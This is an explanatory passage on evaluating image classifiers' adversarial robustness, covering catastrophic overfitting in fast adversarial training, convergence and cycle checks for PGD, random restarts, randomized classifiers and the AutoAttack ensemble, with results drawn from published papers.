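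### Catastrophic overfitting

A weak attack used in training can have a more dramatic effect than one used in testing, as in the logit pairing case. Because adversarial training with multi-step PGD is slow, researchers have tried to train with FGSM, which takes one gradient step per image. The network sometimes learns to resist only that one-step attack. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting and defined it as a sudden drop in accuracy against PGD to 0% on the training data.

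They trained CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 and tested them with PGD-50×10:

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD-50×10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
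| PGD-7 | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The FGSM runs took about 12 minutes and the PGD-7 run took 69. Training with a single-step attack can produce a fairly robust network, and Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders don't need strong attacks during training. Defenders still need them for testing, because accuracy on unaltered images doesn't show which two of the four FGSM networks failed, and all four used the same amount of attack compute per training image.

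Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one of these collapses. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have thought the network had become about twice as robust.

FGSM finds the best possible perturbation if the gradient is the same throughout the permitted region, because the direction that raises the loss at the original image then raises it everywhere. To test how nearly this holds, Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine between the two is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. During the collapse, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05. The gradient at the original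 image was now a poor predictor of the gradient elsewhere in the region, so one large step in its direction was almost useless. PGD, which recomputes the gradient as it moves, still found adversarial examples.

The effect doesn't require a large network. They reproduced it with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71.

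Random starts during training make the collapse less likely but don't rule it out. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, random starts extended the range in which FGSM training worked from ε = 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy against PGD was 0%. They argue that a random start makes the average perturbation smaller, so the gradient at the start is a better guide to the loss at the end. To support this, they trained with FGSM from the original image using a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255. With training stopped before any collapse, this gave about 45% accuracy, the same as FGSM with a random start. Two-step PGD training also collapsed, though only at larger ε. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start postponed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

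Chance also affects whether a network collapses. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a control experiment used the same recipe with FGSM to train three networks from different random seeds, and one collapsed. A single training run that produces a robust network is therefore weak evidence that the training method is reliable.

One-step training is less likely to collapse in some settings. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at ε = 2/255 or 4/255. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compared training from scratch with adjusting a small part of an already trained network. On a dataset of 256 object categories, FGSM training from scratch ended with almost no accuracy under PGD-10 at ε = 8, while the adjusted networks stayed stable up to about twice that bound. *SORA* (2026) groups the many remedies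 for collapse by strategy, including added randomness and step sizes that adapt during training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network every 100 batches to see the collapse in more detail. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from a running average, which had stayed robust, to the collapsed weights. Along the way, accuracy under PGD-10 lost between 69% and 77% of its starting value, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%, so it is almost no help in detecting the collapse.

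Some multi-step attacks also fail to reveal the collapse. Pan found that accuracy under PGD-3, with steps of 2/255, rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed. The perturbation bound was 8/255, but three such steps change a pixel value by at most 6/255, so an attack that starts at the original image can't reach the bound.

These collapsed networks are a clear example of how a robustness claim can be true for a specific attack but have no practical value. Assuming a realistic limit on the attacker's compute does not help the defender either, because PGD-10 takes only seven more gradient steps than PGD-3.

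### Testing for convergence

An evaluator can make a basic check before running anything, by comparing the distance that an attack can cover with the width of the region. The table gives both in levels out of 255:

| Attack | ε | Step size | Steps | Distance covered, at most | Width of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan, PGD-3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| Kannan and colleagues, longest attack | 16 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
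| Mądry and colleagues, PGD-7 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| Mądry and colleagues, PGD-20 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 16 |
| Wong and colleagues, each PGD-50 run | 8 | 2 | 50 | 100 | 16 |

An attack that can cross the region several times may still stop too early. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of iterations. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack needs more iterations. They also suggest doubling the iterations and checking that the success rate stays the same.

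With a fixed step size, the evaluator can get every point on the curve up to 2*n* steps, including the one at *n*, from a single run of 2*n* steps by recording when each image is first misclassified.

The doubling test would have exposed some of the weak evaluations described earlier if the evaluator had repeated it until the result stopped changing. ViT-B/16, the pretrained network that did much worse after 200 steps than after 10, must have got a good deal worse in at least one of the doublings in between. A single comparison can mislead if both runs are too short. For example, on a loss surface that takes 100 steps to escape, attacks of 10 and 20 steps might fail equally often.

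The curve may never become perfectly flat. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* reports results at 500 and 1,000 steps for two models on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 45.02% to 44.93% on one model and from 40.30% to 40.22% on the other, a difference of eight or nine images out of 10,000. That is close enough to convergence for a headline figure, but the attack needed more than 500 steps to find a few of the adversarial examples.

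Carlini and colleagues also advise trying different step sizes. The meaning of the result depends on whether the number of steps changes too. Some attacks tie the two together. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten-step training attack used steps of 2ε/10, so that ten steps covered the width of the region. Doubling the steps of such an attack and halving their size keeps the total distance the same, so it tests only whether finer steps help. To test whether a longer search helps, an evaluator can double the steps at a fixed size. A larger step size can also help on its own, as it did on the CIFAR-10 defense whose output scores Croce and Hein rescaled.

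Other checks can catch a misconfigured attack. An iterative attack should succeed more often than a one-step attack, and a larger ε should always raise the success rate. Carlini and colleagues also suggest plotting the attacker's objective on a single image. The objective should improve on most steps, and if it doesn't, a smaller step size may help.

### Detecting cycles

An evaluator can use cycle detection to find individual images on which more iterations won't help, which a success curve can't show because it describes the whole test set. In standard PGD with a fixed step size, the next point depends only on the current one. If the attack returns to a perturbation it has already visited, it will repeat the same sequence forever. Every point in that sequence has already failed, so the evaluator can stop the run without changing its result.

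Doldo and colleagues implemented this by storing a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and comparing each new fingerprint with those already stored. They tested 12 adversarially robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, running the attack for up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. The cycles they observed lay on the boundary of the permitted region, and the attack often alternated between two points.

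When PGD succeeded, it took a median of two or three steps on every model, and a mean of between three and eight. Some images take much longer, and Doldo and colleagues warn that they can need thousands of iterations. Nobody knows in advance which images these are, so an evaluator without cycle detection has to run the full number of iterations on every image on which PGD fails.

Cycle detection cut the number of PGD iterations by about 90% to 96% on eight of the 12 models, and by 42% and 46% on two others. The reduction was less than 2% on the two CIFAR-100 models whose accuracy was still falling slightly after 500 steps, because PGD had hardly ever entered a cycle by step 1,000.

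These savings weaken the argument that long attacks take too much compute. On ConvNeXt-L, a large ImageNet model, PGD with cycle detection took an average of 69 steps per attacked image instead of about 750, and gave the same accuracy. PGD-20 would still save roughly three-quarters of those 69 steps but leave the evaluator unsure whether more steps would have helped.

Most successful attacks succeed early, and a short attack is probably almost good enough on many adversarially trained models. But the released logit pairing model withstood 20 steps much better than 100, so an evaluator has to run a longer attack at least once to find out which kind of model they have.

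The proof that a cycle will continue requires a fixed step size and a gradient that is always the same at the same point. So it doesn't apply to a defense that makes random choices each time it classifies an image, or to an attack with momentum, whose next step depends on earlier steps as well as the current position.

### What a plateau leaves open

Convergence means only that more iterations of the same attack no longer help. It doesn't show that the attack has found every adversarial example. If the gradient rounds to zero at the starting point, 20 steps and 20,000 give the same result. The attack then passes the doubling test without having searched the region.

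A plateau can also be misleading when the gradients work normally. One of Doldo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had 59.61% accuracy under PGD. On the images it still classified correctly, the attack entered a cycle after an average of 35 steps, so more steps from the same starting points could not have lowered the accuracy. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size, lowered it to 58.38%. More than 1% of the test images therefore had adversarial examples that the converged attack had missed.

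Auto-PGD was weaker on another CIFAR-10 model in the same comparison, leaving 70.09% accuracy compared with 59.05% for plain PGD. An evaluator who switched entirely to Auto-PGD would therefore have lost far more than they gained. Doldo and colleagues also tried keeping plain PGD and jumping to a new random point whenever it entered a cycle. On the model with 59.61% accuracy, this found adversarial examples for 27 more of the 10,000 test images.

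## Random restarts and rare successes

PGD could reach adversarial examples for those 27 images, but not from its first starting points. Extra iterations would not have found them because the runs had entered cycles. A restart, however, may climb toward a different local maximum.

*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single-number input and a three-class model. The attack tries to raise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score. Increasing the number favours one wrong class, but never by enough to change the label within the bound. Decreasing it favours the other wrong class, which overtakes the correct one before the lower limit. A run that starts above the original value moves to the upper limit and stays there, with the label still correct. A run that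 starts below moves to the lower limit and succeeds. Each run therefore has a 50% chance of success, however many iterations it gets.

### The chance of at least one success

For a given image, let *p* be the probability that one run of the attack succeeds from a random starting point. The starting points are independent, so *r* runs all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*r*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is

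$$1-(1-p)^r.$$

If each run from a random starting point has probability *p* = 0.5 of finding an adversarial example, at least one of two runs succeeds 75% of the time. If only one starting point in a thousand leads to an adversarial example, *p* is 0.001, and the chance of finding one is about 1% after 10 runs, 63% after 1,000 and over 99.99% after 10,000. An attacker who continues until the first success needs 1/*p* runs on average, or 1,000 in this case.

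The formula also shows that a few failed restarts are weak evidence of robustness. An image with *p* = 0.26 has about a 5% chance of withstanding ten restarts. After a large number *r* of failures, an evaluator can rule out values of *p* above roughly 3/*r* with 95% confidence, so even 10,000 failures are compatible with a *p* of 0.0003. And *p* can be zero for an image that has adversarial examples, if the attack can't reach them from any starting point.

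Each image has its own *p*, and it is a mistake to put the average into the formula. With *N* test images, the expected measured robust accuracy after *r* restarts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^r.$$

Suppose a single run succeeds on 10% of images for each of two models. On the first model, each run has probability *p* = 0.1 of succeeding on any image, and 50 restarts reduce accuracy to about 0.5%. On the second, the attack succeeds on a tenth of the images from every starting point and never succeeds on the others, so accuracy stays at 90%. Predicting the effect of restarts from the average *p* overstates it whenever images differ, because the first run succeeds on the easiest images and later runs gain nothing from them. An evaluator can't tell from single-start accuracy which model they have.

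### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach and colleagues tested the two other defenses that Kannan and colleagues had proposed alongside adversarial logit pairing. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of randomly paired original images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Both take less compute than adversarial logit pairing because they need no attack during training. Kannan and colleagues had not released models trained with these methods, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own, adding random noise to the training images as Kannan and colleagues had.

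They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images per dataset. One dataset was MNIST, a collection of grey 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, with a bound of 76.5 levels out of 255. The other was CIFAR-10, with a bound of 16 levels. They first ran PGD at its default settings, then a longer attack with larger steps, and finally the longer attack with many restarts. On MNIST these were 40 steps of 2.55 levels, 200 steps of 50 levels, and the same 200 steps with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10 they were 10 steps of 2 levels, 400 steps of 4 levels, and the same 400 steps with 100 restarts. The table gives the measured robust accuracy:

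| Dataset and training method | Default, one start | Longer run and larger steps, one start | Same run with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
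| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

More compute doesn't fully explain the first drop on MNIST. The attack took five times as many steps as the default attack, but each step was also almost 20 times as large. The default attack could move a pixel value by at most 102 levels in a region 153 levels wide, so from some starting points it couldn't reach the opposite edge. Three or four of the larger steps are enough to cross the region.

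Restarts alone caused the second drop. They lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing by 34 percentage points (340 of the 1,000 images) and that of adversarial training by 4.7 points. The average-*p* formula would have predicted neither result. Logit squeezing had an average *p* of 0.61, so five restarts should have reduced its accuracy to less than 1%, but it was still 5.0% after 10,000. For adversarial training, 100 restarts should have reduced accuracy to almost zero.

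Restarts can also change which defense ranks higher. On MNIST, adding adversarial logit pairing to adversarial training seemed to help slightly when the attack used a single start, but with 10,000 restarts the combination was 2.3 points worse than adversarial training alone. The apparent advantage disappeared, but the difference is only 23 images, which is weak evidence that the combination is less robust.

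To see why restarts mattered so much, Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final losses of 10,000 PGD runs on individual MNIST images, using the model trained with clean logit pairing. When the loss is above −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, the correct class has a probability below 0.1, so at least one of the nine other classes must have a higher probability. For some images, only a few runs reached that threshold, so PGD could find an adversarial example only from a good starting point.

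Using a lot of compute on a different attack did not have the same effect. Mosbach and colleagues also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs at random nearby points. With 8,192 samples at each of 200 steps, it made roughly 1.6 million forward passes per image and reduced logit squeezing's accuracy on MNIST to 54.1%. A single run of PGD-200 with the larger steps reduced it to 39.0% in 400 passes.

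On CIFAR-10, by contrast, most of the accuracy loss came before the restarts. The logit squeezing model lost 25.3 points, 20 of them to the longer run with larger steps. Under the default attack, it seemed clearly more robust than the adversarially trained model, with 27.0% accuracy compared to 16.0%, but it was slightly worse after the longer run and much worse after the restarts.

Restarts also mattered for a model that Kannan and colleagues had trained themselves with adversarial logit pairing on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Its accuracy under targeted attack fell from 31.8% at the default settings to 10.0% with 400 larger steps, and to 3.6% with 100 restarts of that longer attack.

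All of these adversarial examples lie within the original perturbation bound, so they count against a worst-case claim even if only one start in a thousand finds them. The models are deterministic, so they misclassify the same adversarial example every time. A compute-bounded claim also depends on how many passes the attack needs. An image with *p* = 0.001 takes 1,000 runs of PGD-200 on average, or 400,000 passes. The result with 10,000 restarts therefore doesn't refute a claim limited to 400 passes, although the single-start result shows that such a claim can't exceed 39.0% for logit squeezing on MNIST.

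### The 100,000-restart experiment

Mądry and colleagues had used even more restarts to find that local maxima have similar losses. They took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss levelled off. The final losses fell within a narrow range, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. However, the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the loss dipped between them. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does.

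The narrow range of final losses that Mądry and colleagues found is compatible with the results for logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, since they did not test networks trained with either method. The range depends on the model, so an evaluator can't assume it will be narrow for a new defense. Restarts can matter even when the range is narrow. If it includes the loss at which the label changes, some runs succeed and others fail.

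Five images are also too few to estimate how often this happens across a test set. Mądry and colleagues' public attack competitions give a better estimate. In *mnist challenge* (2017), they released an adversarially trained network and listed its accuracy under attack on all 10,000 MNIST test images. Accuracy was 92.52% under PGD-100 and 89.62% under PGD-100×50, so the restarts found adversarial examples for 290 more images. If 2.9% of images require restarts, a random sample of five has an 86% chance of including none of them.

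Later entrants used more elaborate attacks, but when submissions closed in May 2022, the lowest accuracy on the list was 88.00%, from August 2021. Fifty restarts of ordinary PGD had therefore achieved almost two-thirds of the drop in accuracy from the single-start result to the best one. Gowal and colleagues reached 88.21% with plain PGD after tuning its optimizer, loss and step size.

The companion competition, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), shows a similar pattern. Accuracy was 47.04% under PGD-20, 45.21% with ten restarts, and 44.71% under the best attack listed by August 2018. A year later, Gowal and colleagues reported 44.03%. The single-start figures for these two networks were too high by about 3 to 4.5 points. An error of that size matters when researchers compare similar defenses, but it doesn't suggest that adversarial training had failed.

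Restarts often make even less difference on adversarially trained models. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), going from 5 to 20 restarts of a 40-step attack lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by only about 0.2 points. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), Yamamura, Sato and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on 17 robust CIFAR-100 models, and using five restarts instead of one raised its success rate by 0.07 to 0.36 points. Huang and colleagues ranked 20 pretrained networks by a score based on a ten-step attack, and the rankings with one and five restarts had a correlation above 0.97. A handful of restarts is therefore a reasonable routine choice, but even 20 are unlikely to find an adversarial example when each restart succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001.

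A check with many more restarts had a larger effect. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a shrunken version of ImageNet before tuning it on CIFAR-10. The network's accuracy was 57.4% under PGD-20 and 57.2% under PGD-100, so it would have passed the test for convergence. Mosbach, who was not an author of the paper, then ran PGD-100×1000 on 1,000 test images and measured 52.9%.

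Some of the 4.3-point difference may come from the choice of images. With 1,000 images, the sampling error is about ±3 points at 95% confidence, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not give the single-start accuracy on the same subset. Restarts probably did find adversarial examples that longer runs had missed, but it is hard to say how many. The result still supports the paper's main claim, because 52.9% is 7.1 points above what ordinary adversarial training achieved against a much weaker attack.

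### Dividing a budget between steps and restarts

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between fewer long runs and many short ones. Let *p*(*n*) be the probability that a run of *n* steps succeeds on a given image. A budget of *B* gradient steps pays for *B*/*n* runs, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p(n))^{B/n}.$$

Suppose the budget is 1,000 steps, and a run on some image never succeeds within 10 steps but succeeds 2% of the time within 50, 3% within 100 and 4% within 1,000. PGD-10×100 then always fails, while PGD-50×20 succeeds with probability 33%, PGD-100×10 with 26% and PGD-1000 with 4%. Very short runs end before they can succeed, and most of the steps in a very long run add little to its chance of success. When *p*(*n*), the probability that a run succeeds within *n* steps, is small, the best run length is roughly the *n* with the highest *p*(*n*)/*n*, the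 chance of success per gradient step.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, and they differ between images. Gowal and colleagues call the trade-off "unclear" when compute is limited. As a rule of thumb, they suggest tuning the optimizer, loss and step size with a single start, then using the remaining compute for restarts. This is sensible if the tuning includes enough steps for the attack to converge. On the released logit pairing model, for example, many runs of 20 steps might have been a poor substitute for fewer runs of 100.

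An attack's running time usually grows more slowly than the number of restarts, because later runs can skip the images that earlier runs broke. In a timing test by Yamamura and colleagues, five restarts of Auto-PGD took 22 minutes, about 3.3 times as long as one restart, which took just under 7.

Besides using uniformly random starting points, an attacker can vary restarts by aiming each one at a different wrong class, as Gowal and colleagues do. In their one-number example, two such runs always succeed, since one of them targets the class that can win. They also simulated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On inputs that had an adversarial example, two restarts of ordinary PGD succeeded 96.16% of the time, while one run per wrong class always succeeded. That guarantee doesn't extend to deep networks in general, where either method can do better.

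Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) instead choose starting points that produce different logits, since random pixel changes may have little effect on the model's output. PGD with these starting points lowered the accuracy of recently proposed defenses by 1 to 17 points more than existing attacks did. Croce and Hein start new runs of their FAB attack at half the distance of the smallest adversarial change found so far. *WITCHcraft* (2019) avoids restarts by varying the step size at random within one run. It outperformed PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and its advantage on CIFAR-10 grew with the number of steps, which suggests that long runs with a fixed step size waste some of their compute.

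### Chance errors in randomized classifiers

The restart formula means something different when the classifier itself makes random choices. Suppose it adds fresh noise each time it sees an image and mislabels a particular photograph 1% of the time. Someone who submits the unaltered photograph 200 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong label.

An ordinary attack can make that many attempts. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* checked for a misclassification at every step of every restart, or about 200 times per image with 40 steps and five restarts. This is the right procedure for a deterministic model, where one misclassification proves that an adversarial example exists. If the evaluator applied it to a randomized classifier and kept adding restarts, every image with any chance of error would eventually be counted as misclassified, even if the attack had no effect.

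A fair test separates the search from the scoring. The attack may use any number of steps and restarts, but it must produce a single altered image. The evaluator then classifies that image many times with fresh randomness and compares its error rate with that of the original. An image that was misclassified once by luck will usually have an error rate near 1% in these repeated trials, whereas a real adversarial example will keep producing errors. Averaging gradients over the random choices can help the attack find a better image, but it doesn't replace this final check.

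Fixing the noise during both the search and the scoring would also remove the chance errors, but it would reveal the random draws to the attacker, which the usual white-box threat model does not allow. An image that fools the classifier under one draw of noise may not fool it under another.

Some defenses reduce the problem by taking a vote. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, add noise to a network's internal features, draw 100 samples and return the most frequent label. A class that wins only 1% of the draws has almost no chance of winning the vote, so repeated votes on the same image nearly always return the same label. If two classes are almost tied, the result can still change between votes, and the evaluator should repeat the whole vote before counting a success. Addepalli and colleagues also report that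 their model's accuracy was stable under attacks with 1,000 steps and with 10 restarts.

How to score the repeated classifications depends on how many times the attacker can submit an image. If they can submit it only once, the evaluator should report the average accuracy over the classifier's random choices. If they can submit it 200 times and need only one error, chance errors are a real weakness and the evaluator should count them. The threat model should then state the number of submissions, and the evaluator should classify the unaltered image the same number of times, so that readers can see how much of the failure rate is due to the perturbation.

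## Attack ensembles, and more compute versus a better attack

A restart changes where an attack begins but not how it searches. If the loss it follows gives poor directions, thousands of restarts can fail on an image that a different attack would break quickly. Evaluators therefore often run an attack ensemble, which means several different attacks on each image, and count the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Here is an invented test with five images and three attacks, showing the model's label after each attack:

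| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 2 | wrong | correct | correct | wrong |
| 3 | correct | wrong | correct | wrong |
| 4 | correct | correct | wrong | wrong |
| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
| Measured robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 20% |

The best single attack leaves 60% accuracy and the ensemble leaves 20%, because the attacks succeed on different images. Attack C is the weakest on its own, but without it the ensemble would leave 40%. In general, let *s<sub>ij</sub>* be 1 if the model still labels image *i* correctly after attack *j*, and 0 otherwise. Then

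$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_j s_{ij}\;\le\;\min_j\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_{ij}.$$

The left side is the ensemble's figure, and the right side is the best single attack's. They are equal only if the best attack breaks every image that any other attack breaks.

An attacker with the weights can check each altered image with one forward pass and submit one that works, so choosing the most successful attack for each image after the fact is fair to the defender. The attacker doesn't know in advance which attack will work, so a comparison with a compute-bounded claim should count the compute for every attack run up to the first success.

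### The components of AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack because researchers often tested their defenses badly, even when they tried to follow published guidelines. Croce and Hein traced many of these failures to PGD's fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, and wanted a test that needs no tuning.

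Two of AutoAttack's four components use Auto-PGD, the version of PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size mentioned earlier. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the permitted region, and can halve it at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if it did not halve it at that checkpoint and the highest loss found has not increased since. After halving, it continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

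Auto-PGD's checkpoints scale with the total budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations explores with large steps for much longer than a run of 100. Croce and Hein found that longer runs raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher final loss. An evaluator therefore has to run Auto-PGD separately for each budget, whereas with a fixed step size the first 100 iterations of a long run give the result of a 100-iteration run.

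One Auto-PGD component maximises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a loss that Croce and Hein designed, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-c}{t_1-t_3}.$$

Here *c* is the model's output score for the correct class, *w* is the highest score of any wrong class, and *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>3</sub> are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class has a score of 10 and the next two have 7 and 2, the loss is −3/8. Multiplying every score by a million doesn't change the loss, so a defense can't disable it by inflating its scores, as it can with cross-entropy. AutoAttack uses a targeted version, with one run for each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the unaltered image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

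The third component is a targeted version of FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest adversarial change. The untargeted version needs gradients for every class at each step, which takes too much compute and memory with ImageNet's many classes. The targeted version tries nine classes, one at a time, so the compute and memory it needs don't grow with the number of classes.

The fourth attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that improve its objective, so it can make progress even on a model whose gradients are useless.

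| Component | Runs and length | Passes on an image that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy loss | 1 run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR loss | 9 runs of 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 runs of 100 iterations | about 2,700 |
| Square Attack | 1 run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The total is about 9,700 passes, and more than half go to the component that doesn't use gradients. AutoAttack runs its components in sequence and drops an image once one of them succeeds, so the average number of passes depends on the model. *Adversarial Frontiers* reports an average of 7,566 passes on a model with 77.1% robust accuracy, close to 77.1% of 9,700. On models with almost no robustness, the average was about 200, which is what the first component uses alone.

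### What AutoAttack found in published defenses

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. On 48 of them it gave a lower accuracy than the authors had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. The table shows five of the models for which the original attack settings are known:

| Defense and dataset | Original attack | Reported accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
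|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble diversity, CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 | 10 steps of ε/10 | 34.0% | 1.02% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-20 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Wong and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | PGD-50×10 | 46.06% | 43.21% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | PGD-100×50 | 89.62% | 88.50% |
| Local linearisation, CIFAR-10 | PGD variant, 200 steps, 180 restarts | 52.81% | 52.84% |

The last row shows the only model on which AutoAttack did worse than the original evaluation, by three images in 10,000. That evaluation used up to 72,000 passes per image, more than seven times AutoAttack's maximum. On the MNIST model, compute was nearly equal, since PGD-100×50 takes up to 10,000 passes. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy on that model to 88.56% with 5,000 forward passes and no gradients, a stronger result than fifty restarts of PGD achieved with up to twice as many passes.

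Some of the largest drops were on defenses that had seemed much stronger than ordinary adversarial training. Bilateral adversarial training, by Wang and Zhang, fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93% on CIFAR-10. An MNIST defense fell from 64.25% to 0.00%.

On most models, the ensemble found few adversarial examples that its best component had missed. On the CIFAR-10 model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, the difference was one image. The ensemble's main benefit is that the evaluator doesn't have to guess which component will work. Every component was far from the best on some model. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy up to 89 points higher than the best attack on the same model did, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best.

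### Compute, method and adaptation

Lower accuracy under a new attack can have three causes. The attacker may have run the same method for longer, used a better loss or step rule with the same amount of compute, or changed the attack to suit the defense. These often happen together, so an evaluator has to change one at a time to tell them apart.

Croce and Hein gave each attack 100 iterations and five restarts and compared several step rules and losses on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.84%, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. With the DLR loss, they left 50.47% and 48.53%. The better step rule therefore lowered average accuracy by about one or two points, and the better loss lowered it by about four or five. With DLR, Auto-PGD also beat the best of six PGD versions on 35 of the 43 models, even though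 choosing the best of six gives PGD six times the compute.

The averages hide how much more the choice of attack matters for some models than for others. For the CIFAR-10 model from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, accuracy under attack stayed between 60% and 64% for every combination of loss and step rule. For bilateral adversarial training, accuracy under Auto-PGD was 67.77% with cross-entropy and 36.58% with DLR, so changing the loss removed about 31 points of the defense's apparent robustness with the same compute.

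An attack that maximises cross-entropy can fail even when the gradients work and the attacker has unlimited compute. Suppose one altered image gives the correct class a probability of 0.34 and two wrong classes 0.33 each, while another gives the correct class 0.40 and the wrong classes 0.45 and 0.15. Only the second image is misclassified, but the first has the higher cross-entropy loss because its correct class has the lower probability. A perfect optimiser would therefore return the first image, and the attack would be recorded as a failure. The margin loss introduced earlier ranks the second image higher.

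Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this kind of mismatch between loss and goal in many evaluations. They circumvented all 13 defenses they studied from leading machine learning conferences, even though nearly all came with an adaptive attack by their own authors. One defense used a separate detector for each class to reject suspicious images. The original attack tried to fool every detector at once, although only the detector for the predicted class mattered. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one class and its detector at a time, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

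More steps did help against ensemble diversity, a defense that trains several networks to make varied predictions. The original attacks ran for 10 steps of ε/10, so they could barely reach the edge of the permitted region from the original image. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened a standard attack in stages, with the perturbation limit at ε = 0.01. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26% without adding compute. Going from 10 to 250 steps then lowered it to 10%, and repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different attack, which didn't exist when the defense was published, succeeded on the remaining images.

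The stages only approximately separate the effect of step size from the effect of compute. Taking more of the small steps would also have covered more distance, so if Tramèr and colleagues had raised the number of steps first, some of the 22 points attributed to step size would have been attributed to compute. But the experiment shows that the original budget was enough to reach 26%.

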